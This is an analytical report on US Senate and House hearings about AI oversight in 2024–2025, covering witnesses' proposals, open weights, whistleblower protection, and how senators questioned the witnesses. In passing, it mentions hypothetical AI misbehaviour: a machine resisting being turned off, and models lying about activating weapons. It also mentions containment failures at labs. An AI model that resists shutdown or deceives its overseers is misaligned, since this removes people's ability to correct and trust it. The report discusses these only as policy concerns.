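Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Mitchell said she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She could understand the idea of a system that does well on many tasks that people also do, but she thought it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human-like. She also said that pursuing AGI "might be inherently problematic" if nobody specifies the tasks.

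In her written testimony, Mitchell called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of being unclear. Developers collect as much data as they can, and the data happens to contain examples of many tasks. The resulting system is hard to evaluate because engineers cannot plan tests for uses that nobody has named. If they know a system will look for cancer, they can measure how many real cancers it finds and check whether it does worse for women. Mitchell suggested building models for specific tasks, which would allow more rigorous analysis and keep each system within the field where it is supposed to help.

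Toner also accepted that experts disagree about what AGI means, but she treated the race to build it as a fact that Congress had to prepare for. Mitchell questioned whether companies should be trying to build AGI at all. A senator could accept both points, and would then have reason to prepare for AGI and to steer research money elsewhere.

Mitchell's proposal would make systems easier to test, but a narrow system can still be dangerous. A criminal could do enormous damage with a model that only finds flaws in software. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to sell one model for many jobs, and Mitchell did not propose forbidding this.

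### What each witness asked for

Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI "might not be that important" to a legislator. Stuart Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of people who had dedicated their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. Harris was unsure what he thought of that threat, but he found "almost no disagreement" between the policies they wanted and the ones he wanted. If he is right, Congress can act without first settling when AGI will arrive or whether AI threatens humanity. Mitchell made nearly the same claim, that the solutions to current harms and to existential risk are "largely the same".

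The table lists the witnesses' main proposals. Harris's come from the transcript that Hendrix published.

| Witness | What companies would have to do | What the government would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Disclose training data, test results, risk management, internal use and incidents; have some systems audited; face clearer liability for harm | Research on measuring AI and making it safe; licences for auditors; more technical staff; whistleblower protection |
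| Saunders | Accept third-party testing before and after deployment, and share the results | An independent oversight body; a contact point and legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Mitchell | Document data, models and foreseeable harms; show that systems treat groups fairly; disclose AI-generated media | Research grants; money for standards and public computing resources; whistleblower protection and advice |
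| Harris | Obtain licences and register systems; accept liability for products; embed hard-to-remove labels in AI-generated content | Higher pay for technical staff; more money for the AI Safety Institute |

*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, identifies three recurring requests: whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight. The witnesses wanted different versions of these. Saunders wanted a contact point because employees cannot tell which part of the government understands their concern or could act on it. Mitchell wanted companies to explain whistleblowing to new staff, and doubted that legal protection alone would achieve much, since an employer can easily punish someone and give another reason.

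Toner favoured outside testing by independent, federally licensed auditors, who could see confidential material without making it public. Mitchell similarly proposed audits under non-disclosure agreements. The federal AI Safety Institute had recently agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before and after release. Both witnesses welcomed this, although Toner said its success would depend on what the testers could access and when. Mitchell worried that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse a model.

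Harris's proposal for licences was the most demanding. He compared them to licences in law and medicine, which a person can lose by breaking the profession's code. His code for AI would require companies to design systems that do not harm people, discriminate, or give false advice that leads to harm. No current system could meet that standard every time, so a regulator would have to decide how much failure to allow. Toner had written that no agreed scientific method existed for assessing the risks AI models pose. The research that she and Mitchell wanted would therefore probably have to come before a licence could provide much evidence of safety.

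### Do the same laws serve both aims?

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, make a fuller version of Harris's argument. They warn that the feud between the two camps, which they call "doomers" and "ethicists", is helping industry lobbyists. They name several policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, including audits, liability, disclosure and more expertise in government. They also propose a public system for tracking AI incidents, like those for aviation and cybersecurity, and suggest that federal agencies require independent auditors to certify at least some of the AI they buy. They do not claim that this is a complete programme.

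Harris's argument also has support from the other camp. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears that people will lose control of AI, testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. According to *The Future is Here*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he called for liability incentives, licences, standards and independent audits, which is close to Harris's own list. But Bengio also wanted research on how to protect society from rogue AIs, which would not help someone denied a job by a biased hiring system.

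The two camps agree more about institutions than about what those institutions should do. The same law could authorise one auditor to check whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, and another to check whether a chatbot can help plan a biological attack. These audits need different experts and different tests. A regulator that couldn't fund both would have to choose between them, which Harris wanted to avoid.

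Some measures also serve mainly one camp. Protecting model weights from foreign spies is mainly a defence against catastrophic risk. Saunders recommended testing for dangerous capabilities and adding requirements once a model reaches a certain level, which serves the same main purpose. Arnold and Toner's list includes neither weight security nor such thresholds. Paying journalists whose work appears in training data is fair to them but would not keep a powerful system under control. Labels on AI-generated content mainly address deception, although Harris said many of Russell's colleagues worried about deception too.

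Mitchell's best argument for shared solutions concerned training data. She wrote that if developers knew what a model had learned from, they could predict much of what it might do, from producing images of children to activating weapons and lying about it. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can do things unlike anything in its data. Even if it cannot, developers would still have to test the model, because they cannot tell from the data how well it has learned a skill or whether it will use that skill unprompted.

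Mitchell and Toner also differed on when a law should start to apply. Mitchell wanted documentation for "large deployed systems", whereas Toner's disclosure rules would also cover a company's internal use. A law that applied only from deployment could have missed one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI had never meant to release. LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures of their own at around the same time.

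Harris was mostly right about where Congress could begin, because disclosure, audits and liability make sense whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The date matters more when legislators decide what auditors should look for first and whether to regulate models the public has never used.

### Open weights

The sharpest disagreement was over open source, which in AI usually means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Harris preferred to call such models "open weights" or "unsecured". He opposed exempting them from any AI law, mainly because a developer can never get published weights back. He warned the senators to expect requests for an exemption, because companies had pushed hard for one in the European Union.

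Harris had earlier given the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, when Blumenthal asked how companies could keep child sexual abuse material out of their AI tools. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding known images of such abuse in AI training data, and Harris said this model had learned from thousands of them. Months later, while preparing an article, he contacted the companies involved, and Runway ML removed the model from Hugging Face, though he was not sure his questions were the reason. Other copies remained on the site, and Harris said Hugging Face had chosen not to take them down.

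Mitchell, who works for Hugging Face, said she had not been aware of this and offered to follow up. Harris said he did not expect her to answer for the company. She added that searching data for such images may break the law, and that attempts to remove them could censor legitimate material. These are real difficulties for people who examine training data, but they are less of an excuse for hosting a model that others have already identified. Harris also asked why a site would accept new uploads under the same name.

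Mitchell said openness was a matter of degree. She had helped Hugging Face build gates that require people to give personal information or show a training certificate before downloading certain models or data. She did not ask for an exemption from the law, so she and Harris differed mainly over how far partial openness can be trusted. A gate can deter careless and anonymous users, but anyone who gets through can copy the weights and post them elsewhere. That may be tolerable for a model that can do only limited harm, but it would not be for one that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

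Harris's concern about abuse images, like Saunders's concern about theft, is therefore largely about who can get a model's weights. A company gains little by guarding a model from foreign spies if it later publishes the weights.

### Innovation and China

Blumenthal asked all four witnesses about the objection that regulation would slow innovation or help China. This argument has since gained influence. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign against AI rules and a "total reversal in the US federal stance".

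Toner said the effect on innovation should weigh heavily in how Congress designs a law, but that people used it to reject any law at all. She gave credit cards as an example of rules leading to innovation, because banks invented better security once they had to pay for fraud. She also thought people would use AI more if they trusted it, which would bring companies more money for research. She said China already regulated AI quite heavily, had a weak economy, and had limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls. That was a judgement about 2024 and China's position could change, but her argument that light rules need not slow American companies does not depend on China's position.

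Saunders thought a disaster would harm innovation far more than rules would, and recalled that countries cut back on nuclear power after Chernobyl. He wanted the government to set requirements in advance, so that a company would know what it had to do if its model turned out to be dangerous. Otherwise it might discover the problem after spending billions, just when it most wanted to release the product. He also argued that the United States could not keep a lead if another country could steal its best models.

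Harris had collected quotations from AI chief executives calling for regulation, and suggested taking them at their word. This was probably his weakest argument, because he had just described companies that welcome regulation in public while their lobbyists work to weaken it. He argued more convincingly that clear federal rules could cost companies less than lawsuits under decades-old laws or complying with different rules in each state.

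Mitchell proposed that the law specify what companies must demonstrate and leave them to work out how. Her example was privacy, where researchers with a clear goal found ways to guarantee it mathematically, although she did not say that a law had set the goal. She conceded that regulation could backfire if it dictated how developers work. A ban on inferring people's gender, for instance, might prevent a company from checking whether its system discriminates against women.

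These answers make a good case for modest rules but a weaker one for licensing. Research grants and disclosure would delay few products, but companies may have to wait for a licence, and small ones may struggle with the cost. Toner told Blumenthal that "almost all" of the day's recommendations would not inhibit innovation at all, but she did not say which ones might.

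## How did the senators at the hearing respond?

Seven senators, four Democrats and three Republicans, spoke at the September 2024 hearing. None told the witnesses that their warnings were wrong or exaggerated, but most used their time to ask about other subjects.

### Blumenthal and Hawley

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, accepted the warnings in his opening statement, before anyone had testified aloud. He said that AI as smart as people was "very far from science fiction" and described one to three years as "the latest prediction" before the committee. Toner's written testimony had attributed that estimate only to some people in the industry. Blumenthal added his own fear that such a system might have "a mind of its own" in a cyber or nuclear war.

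When Sam Altman testified in May 2023, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", according to the transcript, also published by Hendrix. Haggstrom (2024), in *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, contrasts that misunderstanding with Blumenthal's grasp of the subject sixteen months later, and credits him with having learned quickly.

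Blumenthal seems to have done most of his learning within ten weeks. At a hearing on 25 July 2023, he told three AI experts that their written testimony reinforced people's fears, including "potentially even human extinction", and he spoke of a machine that resists being turned off. He made those remarks, which the Senate Judiciary Committee later printed, more than a year before Toner and Saunders appeared. The two former OpenAI insiders gave him first-hand accounts to support a view he already held.

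Blumenthal argued mainly from the example of social media, where Congress had believed the platforms' promises to look after their users and had responded with "too little too late". He concluded, "don't trust big tech". He hoped AI bills could win the kind of support that the Kids Online Safety Act had just received in the Senate, which passed it 91 to 3. The comparison is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises, but it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. Social media was also a discouraging precedent because Congress had still not passed comprehensive rules for it, as Princeton CITP noted.

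Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, already had a framework for an AI law. It would create an independent oversight body, require companies doing high-risk work to get a licence, require disclosure of AI-made content, and make companies liable for harm. Blumenthal hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly". Near the end of the hearing, he compared the standard he wanted with the one for new drugs, which must be safe and effective before they go on sale.

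When David Evan Harris said the arrival date of AGI might not matter much to a legislator, Blumenthal agreed and said he would not believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years. He compared waiting to putting off pandemic preparations because the last pandemic was a century ago. This is a sensible argument for preparing early when the possible damage is enormous and nobody knows the date, but it doesn't show how likely the damage is. Blumenthal did not ask the witnesses how they had reached their estimates.

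Hawley was more interested in whether the companies had told Congress the truth. He recalled the "rosy predictions" of executives who had sat in the same seats, and said these witnesses "don't have quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture". He put all his questions to Toner. He first asked about the inaccurate information she said Altman had given OpenAI's board, then read Altman's 2023 assurances about testing and audits and asked if they were accurate. She said one could accurately characterise the company's activities that way, and Hawley did not press her. He also said she had left the board partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman properly, which made her departure sound more voluntary than it was.

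In his last question, he praised what Toner had written about China being used as an excuse for doing nothing, and asked her to explain it to his colleagues.

Hawley never said whether he expected AGI soon or feared extinction. In May 2023 he had asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. That July he said "the true nightmare" was a world in which one to three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. His questions to Toner fit that concern. A senator can distrust OpenAI's executives and want a law to restrain them without believing their predictions about AI.

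### Durbin and Kennedy on whether regulation can work

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, introduced himself as a "liberal arts lawyer" with basic questions. He said the government had funded, staffed and built the Manhattan Project, but the work in newer fields such as quantum computing appeared to be all private. He had met a man from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose job was to try to prove that one company's quantum computing effort did not work. Durbin asked whether the government could regulate AI without a team and technology close to what the companies had.

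Margaret Mitchell thought the government could hire the expertise, but said large technology companies were offering pay packages worth a million dollars. Harris recalled that the launch of healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, had shown many people how hard it was for the government to recruit for a large technology project. Agencies had since learned to hire people who had already made their money and would return to industry after a few years, but Harris did not think that approach could last. When the subject came up again, Toner said pay was only part of the problem. She knew several people who were eager to work for the government but found its hiring processes "impossible", and some who were hired had to work on extremely old equipment.

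Congress had passed the AI Training Act in 2022, which Princeton CITP describes as a training programme for federal staff who manage programmes and logistics. That should help officials buy AI sensibly, but testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities requires different expertise, so the Act does little to address Durbin's question.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the most sceptical questions of the afternoon, all about the remedies. He first asked about provenance, Harris's term for ways of showing where content came from. Harris said a company could tell people when they were talking to a bot, put a visible mark on an AI-generated picture, or hide a signal in its pixels that would be harder to crop out. Kennedy called all of these forms of notice and asked how a hidden signal helped a consumer. He then asked if any company was giving proper notice. Harris named one, Google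 DeepMind, and said its SynthID watermark looked good but he had not tested it.

Kennedy next asked what good a licence would do. When Harris drew a comparison with law and medicine, Kennedy asked what the code of behaviour would contain and whether the government would need an agency to enforce it. Harris did not answer yes or no, but mentioned a proposal by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, to make AI engineers liable for malpractice. The proposal suited Kennedy, who wanted to know why existing tort and contract law was not enough. Toner said it was very unclear how courts would divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell an AI system. The nearest precedent was software security, where she said many experts think liability has worked badly.

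Kennedy told the witnesses that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about", and that often he didn't either. He also called them extraordinarily bright, so his complaint was about how they explained themselves. The complaint was fair, because the witnesses described licensing and labelling more clearly in answer to his questions than they had in their opening statements. His questions also revealed that the enforcement of a licence was still unsettled.

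### Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn

Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat, focused on two harms that AI was already causing. She and Kennedy had a bill on paying news organisations for their work, and she asked Mitchell how new AI features could affect journalism. Mitchell said a model trained on old articles can only describe the past, while news is meant to find out what is happening now. Mitchell also said she knew many journalists who had lost their jobs, and she worried that editors working with machine-written text would let through statements they would never have written themselves.

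Klobuchar then turned to elections. She had a bill with Hawley to ban deepfakes that impersonate candidates, and another with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, to require labels on political advertisements made with AI. Both bills were stuck, which probably explains why she did not spend her five minutes on AGI. She said 18 or 19 states, including Texas, had passed laws of their own. Harris added a less obvious danger, a fake video that appears to show someone tampering with election equipment. The presidential election was seven weeks away, and people were already showing Klobuchar clips and asking if they were real.

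Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked Toner and Mitchell about the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both approved, with the reservations described earlier. Padilla then asked how policymakers would know if the arrangement had succeeded. Toner said outsiders would have difficulty telling, because she expected much of the testing to happen in private. She suggested that Congress keep asking the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed.

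He also asked Mitchell to explain, in simple terms, why developers should care how a model's training data affects what it produces. She compared training a model to baking a cake without a recipe. She said a baker knows roughly how adding another egg will change a cake, but developers have no comparable understanding of their training data.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law, overriding state laws, before it started "down the AI path". She cited Meta's announcement that it would train AI on public posts by British users of Facebook and Instagram. Toner replied that Meta was already doing this in the United States. As she understood it, the company had waited in Britain because the law there protected people's data, so Blackburn's example suggested that privacy law worked. Harris said he had looked for a setting to opt out and could not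 find one, because Meta did not offer it to Americans.

Blackburn then asked how systems that think differ from systems that can act, whether they posed different threats, and how this related to AGI. Toner said that companies were already turning chatbots into agents by adding a little software. She cited Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman's idea of an AI that could turn about $100,000 into $1 million. Blackburn did not ask what else such an agent might do, and moved on to Tennessee's musicians and the NO FAKES Act, her bill with Klobuchar and others to protect people's voices and likenesses.

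### The exchange on whistleblowers

After Blackburn finished, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned whistleblowers and invited anyone to say more. Saunders spoke first and described the agreement OpenAI had given him when he resigned, which he said had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems at their company.

He then asked for a government contact who could understand an employee's concern and act on it. He also asked for legal protection that would apply whether someone suspects a violation of the law or a "harm or risk imposed on society".

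Mitchell had tried to work out for herself when an employee could blow the whistle and when doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement. She wished there had been an agency she could call with a hypothetical question. She said it was "you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers would act on the smallest mistake. She also wanted senior managers to make clear that they supported whistleblowing.

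Toner then explained why Saunders's distinction mattered. She said the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". So few laws applied to AI development that many practices that worried employees were legal, and nobody could be sure that existing protections covered reports about them.

Blumenthal restated this in legal terms. He said a company's failure to develop safety and control features may not be illegal, so a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover an employee who reports it, even if the practice is "unethical and harmful". He called the point very important, then asked how companies reward their staff.

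A week later, Whistleblower Network News published its own transcription of this exchange in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), and it agrees in substance with Hendrix's. The Princeton observer, who had worked on whistleblower protection before, extended Toner's argument, writing that a strict line between legal and illegal conduct would postpone many of the most important issues.

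Blumenthal agreed about the problem but did not commit to the proposed solution. Nobody asked the hard questions in drafting such a law: how serious a risk would have to be, what would happen to an employee who was honestly mistaken, and how much confidential information a whistleblower could hand over. Employees at the same company can disagree about whether the same test results show a danger, but a statute at least gives them something to compare the company's behaviour with. No other senator took up the subject. Still, this was among the most useful exchanges of the hearing for anyone writing a bill, because three witnesses from different jobs described the same gap and the chair understood it.

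### How many exchanges dealt with catastrophic risk?

The count below is based on Hendrix's transcript. An exchange means everything a senator asked about one subject, together with the answers, so follow-up questions do not count separately. Statements that did not lead to a question do not count. Each exchange goes in one category, based only on what the senator asked.

Catastrophic risk includes questions about AGI and AI that acts on its own. Company conduct covers how companies build and test AI, treat their staff and lobby legislators. Present harms are those people already suffer, such as deepfakes and loss of privacy. Questions about laws against these harms also belong in that category. Regulatory design covers other questions about whether and how the government should act.

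| Senator | Catastrophic risk | Company conduct | Present harms | Regulatory design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Hawley (R) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Durbin (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kennedy (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Klobuchar (D) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Padilla (D) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blackburn (R) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **7** | **5** | **9** | **23** |

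Blumenthal had five exchanges on company conduct, which covered shrinking safety teams, OpenAI's internal guardrails, Jan Leike's criticisms, rewards for staff, and lobbying in California. He had two on present harms, one about election interference and one about child sexual abuse images. On regulatory design, he asked about whistleblowers, open source, and the effect of rules on innovation.

Some of these choices are debatable. Blumenthal asked about Leike's complaint that OpenAI was not getting ready for its next generation of models, and Saunders answered by talking about biological weapons, so the exchange could count as catastrophic risk. Blackburn's question about agents might not belong in that category, since she asked about threats only in general terms. Depending on these two decisions, catastrophic risk accounts for one to three of the 23 exchanges. Padilla's question about training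 data fits company conduct only loosely. Hawley's three questions about safety at OpenAI count as one exchange, and counting them separately would raise the total for company conduct to nine.

By any of these counts, the senators rarely pursued the most alarming claims. The only exchange that certainly belongs in the catastrophic risk category came at the end, when Blumenthal said he would not ask when AI would be as smart as people unless the witnesses wanted to answer. Saunders then gave the 10% forecast described earlier. Blumenthal took answers from Harris and Mitchell, then closed the hearing without asking about the figure.

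Saunders had also told the senators under oath that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4, and that OpenAI's newest model showed steps towards biological weapons risk. No senator asked about either statement. A senator could have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities, or offered to hear the details in private. Only Blumenthal asked Saunders any question by name. Blackburn addressed a remark to him, then questioned Toner.

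The senators did take up the insiders' more general complaint, that companies under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to police themselves. Company conduct and regulatory design together accounted for 16 of the 23 exchanges. This is unsurprising, since the senators, many of them former prosecutors or attorneys general, know how to question a company's promises but have no obvious way to test a forecast about AGI.

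### What the hearing cannot show

Blumenthal and Hawley, who called this hearing, had both wanted to regulate AI for more than a year. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* said the hearing would "explore guardrails to protect consumers from the harms of AI", which assumes that guardrails are needed. All four witnesses supported new rules. Nobody was there to defend the companies or argue that fears of AGI were overblown, so a sceptical senator would have had to make that case alone.

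The senators also chose to attend. Of the seven who spoke in September 2024, six had been among the subcommittee's eleven members when it met in July 2023, and the seventh, Durbin, came from the full committee. Members who thought the subject was unimportant or opposed regulation could stay away, but members who agreed with the witnesses could also have missed the hearing because of a Senate floor vote and several other hearings that day. Attendance was no worse than in July 2023, when the printed record lists only five senators present to hear the chief executive of Anthropic and two of the world's best-known AI scientists.

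Silence doesn't show agreement either, because the transcript would look the same whatever the senator's reason for it. A senator with five minutes may ask about deepfakes to avoid an argument about human extinction, which they think is far-fetched, or because they are terrified of extinction but have a deepfake bill to pass.

Written questions after the hearing might have shown how the senators' views differed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing has the four written testimonies but no later questions or answers. The committee has published such material for other hearings, including one on chatbots a year later, for which it posted *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), containing replies to Senator Cory Booker. The senators may not have sent any questions after this hearing, or the committee may not have posted them.

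Most reporters paid more attention to AGI than the senators had. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* took its headline from Saunders, and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also led with the danger of human-level AI. Blumenthal was the only senator TechTarget quoted. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) highlighted the claim about stealing OpenAI's models, which no senator had followed up. The Decoder also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had compressed safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, along with the company's reply that it had taken no shortcuts. Toner had alluded to the same concerns at the hearing, but nobody asked her for details. The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation*, a short notice with a video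 of the session, presented the hearing as one about deepfakes and the coming election, which was closer to Klobuchar's concerns.

In *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously*, published in TIME the following month, Colson wrote that policymakers had mostly dismissed AGI as hype and that this hearing "might have broken through". Colson runs the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. As evidence, the article quotes the opening statements of Blumenthal and Hawley, which came before any oral testimony. Blumenthal had been talking about extinction since July 2023, and Hawley's remark was about the witnesses' lack of a vested interest and did not mention AGI.

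## Which insiders testified in 2025, and how did members respond?

Congress kept hearing from people inside AI companies in 2025, but mostly about China or children. Republicans had won control of the Senate in November 2024, and Blumenthal lost the chair of the subcommittee that had heard Toner and Saunders. In April 2025 he told Hawley that he was "still hoping we will continue our work on AI".

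Three former Meta employees testified as whistleblowers and accused the company of misconduct. Toner returned as a policy researcher. Anthropic and Google sent current employees to represent them, and Sam Altman testified for OpenAI. The table lists the main appearances.

| Date in 2025 | Witness | Position | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Sarah Wynn-Williams | Whistleblower, formerly of Meta | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Meta's dealings with China |
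| 7 May | Helen Toner | Policy researcher, formerly on OpenAI's board | House Judiciary subcommittee | Trade secrets and the AI race |
| 8 May | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Senate Commerce | American competitiveness in AI |
| 25 June | Jack Clark | Head of policy at Anthropic | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Why American AI must lead |
| 9 September | Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage | Whistleblowers, formerly of Meta | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Meta's research on child safety |
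| 2 December | Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic employee | Senate Foreign Relations | Chips and China |
| 17 December | Logan Graham and Royal Hansen | Anthropic and Google employees | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Cybersecurity |

### Sarah Wynn-Williams on Meta and China

Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, where she worked from 2011 to 2017. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China* (2025), she told the senators that executives had secretly courted the Chinese government for years and lied to Congress about it. She said they had built censorship tools, which Chinese officials tested, and had been willing to give the Chinese government access to users' data.

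She had documents to support much of this. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, displayed an internal message saying Facebook would agree to give the Chinese government access to Chinese users' data, including data from Hong Kong. He also showed notes of a meeting at which a Chinese official wanted Facebook to deal with the page of Guo Wengui, a dissident living in the United States. Facebook took the page down in 2017, and its general counsel later told senators under oath that China had not pressured it to do so. The notes make that answer hard to believe. The message about user data is weaker evidence, because it describes a plan and doesn't show that China received anything.

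Her claims about AI were less well supported. She said Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies starting in 2015, and she drew a "straight line" from those briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Meta's Llama model. But she had left the company about five years before it released Llama. When Grassley asked whether Meta was now giving China access to AI technology, she cited press reports. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so Chinese researchers could have downloaded the model even without the briefings.

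Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reported that Meta called Wynn-Williams's claims false. The company had already dismissed her recent memoir as a mix of old news and false accusations, and it said it did not operate its services in China. Wynn-Williams replied that Meta had an $18.3 billion business there. Both statements could be partly true, because Meta could sell ads to Chinese businesses without offering Facebook to people in China. But she also said Meta had launched its Oculus virtual reality business there in 2014.

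After she spoke out, she faced something close to what OpenAI's staff had feared, though OpenAI says it never enforced its agreements. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left Meta, and in March 2025 the company persuaded an arbitrator to bar her from promoting her book. Meta had sent notice of the arbitration to an email address from 2007, so she didn't know about it until the order arrived at her front door. She said the order also covered conversations with members of Congress, although a Senate committee wanted to hear from her, and that Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each disparaging statement, even a true one.

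Blumenthal asked her to explain the threat, and she read out a passage warning that legislators or their aides might be "parroting" her statements to the public. He said this also put pressure on the senators, who would have to worry about harming her by repeating what she said. He later established that the words were the arbitrator's. Grassley said companies treat whistleblowers "like skunks at a picnic". He mentioned his letter to OpenAI and said he was working on a bill to protect AI industry whistleblowers, which he introduced five weeks later.

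The other senators were just as sympathetic. Blackburn asked how Meta had covered up harm to children, and Wynn-Williams said it told advertisers when teenagers were feeling worthless. Klobuchar asked whether Meta was an honest broker when it said competition laws would help China, and called the question "a softball". Nobody asked Wynn-Williams how she could know what Llama had done for China. She also suggested that a strong Chinese rival could help Meta by letting it present its own open model as the American alternative. Hawley took up the idea, but neither offered evidence that Meta had planned this.

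In a letter the next day, Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify at a second hearing (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Fifteen months later, his subcommittee was still investigating. In *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026), he raised new allegations about how Meta had treated the whistleblower and said he was examining whether anyone had obstructed the inquiry.

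### Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage on child safety

In September, the subcommittee that had heard Toner and Saunders a year earlier, now chaired by Blackburn, heard from two more former Meta employees. Sattizahn was a researcher there for about six years until 2024. Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) credits five other current and former researchers who joined in the disclosure.

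They alleged that Meta suppressed research showing that its virtual reality products endangered children. In one case, a teenage boy in Germany told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, which summarised a Washington Post story. Privacy law sometimes requires companies to delete data about children, so the supervisor's stated reason matters. But several researchers came forward together, which makes the disclosure harder to dismiss as one employee's grievance.

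Senators responded much as they had to Wynn-Williams. They accused Meta of a cover-up, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, thanked both witnesses and used their testimony to call for new transparency and accountability laws, according to his office's *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (2025). Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, had answered the allegations in the Post's story, and Blackburn later asked Sattizahn in writing whether the company had responded truthfully. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best".

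This testimony describes a situation that could easily arise at a frontier lab, in which a company's own researchers find a danger and their managers prefer not to have it on record. It contains little information about the safety of Meta's AI models.

### Toner's return, and Altman's

Toner's hearing in May was about keeping American AI companies' trade secrets from China. The chair, California Republican Darrell Issa, opened by warning against forced disclosure "under the guise of transparency", according to the printed record, *Protecting Our Edge* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). Toner replied that security and transparency did not have to conflict. She said companies should guard their models, algorithms and datasets, but disclose how they test for dangerous capabilities, what goals they train models to pursue, and how they use AI internally. Where a disclosure might reveal a secret,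 she said, the company could give the information to the government through secure channels or let independent auditors see it on company premises.

Issa introduced Toner by her post at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and an earlier job in philanthropy, but did not mention OpenAI. Her written testimony, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, mentions her two years on OpenAI's board in a single sentence, and no member asked about them. No member asked about AGI either, although she had told them that the leading companies' chief executives expected it within two to five years. She mentioned whistleblower protection twice, and no member followed up.

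Members questioned Toner closely on policy. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the fear of losing to China was a good reason not to regulate. Toner said it was not, and warned only against rigid checklists that would go out of date. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether cooperation between AI companies and the government should be compulsory. "No, most likely not," she said.

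Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked Toner what transparency would involve and included training data in his list of things she wanted companies to disclose. Toner said she would not necessarily ask for that, although she had done so in September 2024. She didn't explain the change, but she was now telling the subcommittee that datasets were among the secrets most worth protecting.

Toner also suggested that Congress make it easier for AI companies to vet and monitor their staff, to reduce the risk of theft. This proposal deserved more attention than it got, because monitoring that detects a spy copying files could also detect an engineer collecting evidence for a regulator, and Toner wanted the law to protect that engineer. To do both, Congress would have to decide which disclosures an employer may not punish.

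Toner also disagreed with a fellow witness, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had alarmed its American competitors that January. Jensen called DeepSeek's methods "straight-up stealing". Toner said the company had probably trained its model partly on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique many American developers also use, and had done real engineering of its own. Neither mentioned Llama, which Wynn-Williams had linked to DeepSeek a month earlier.

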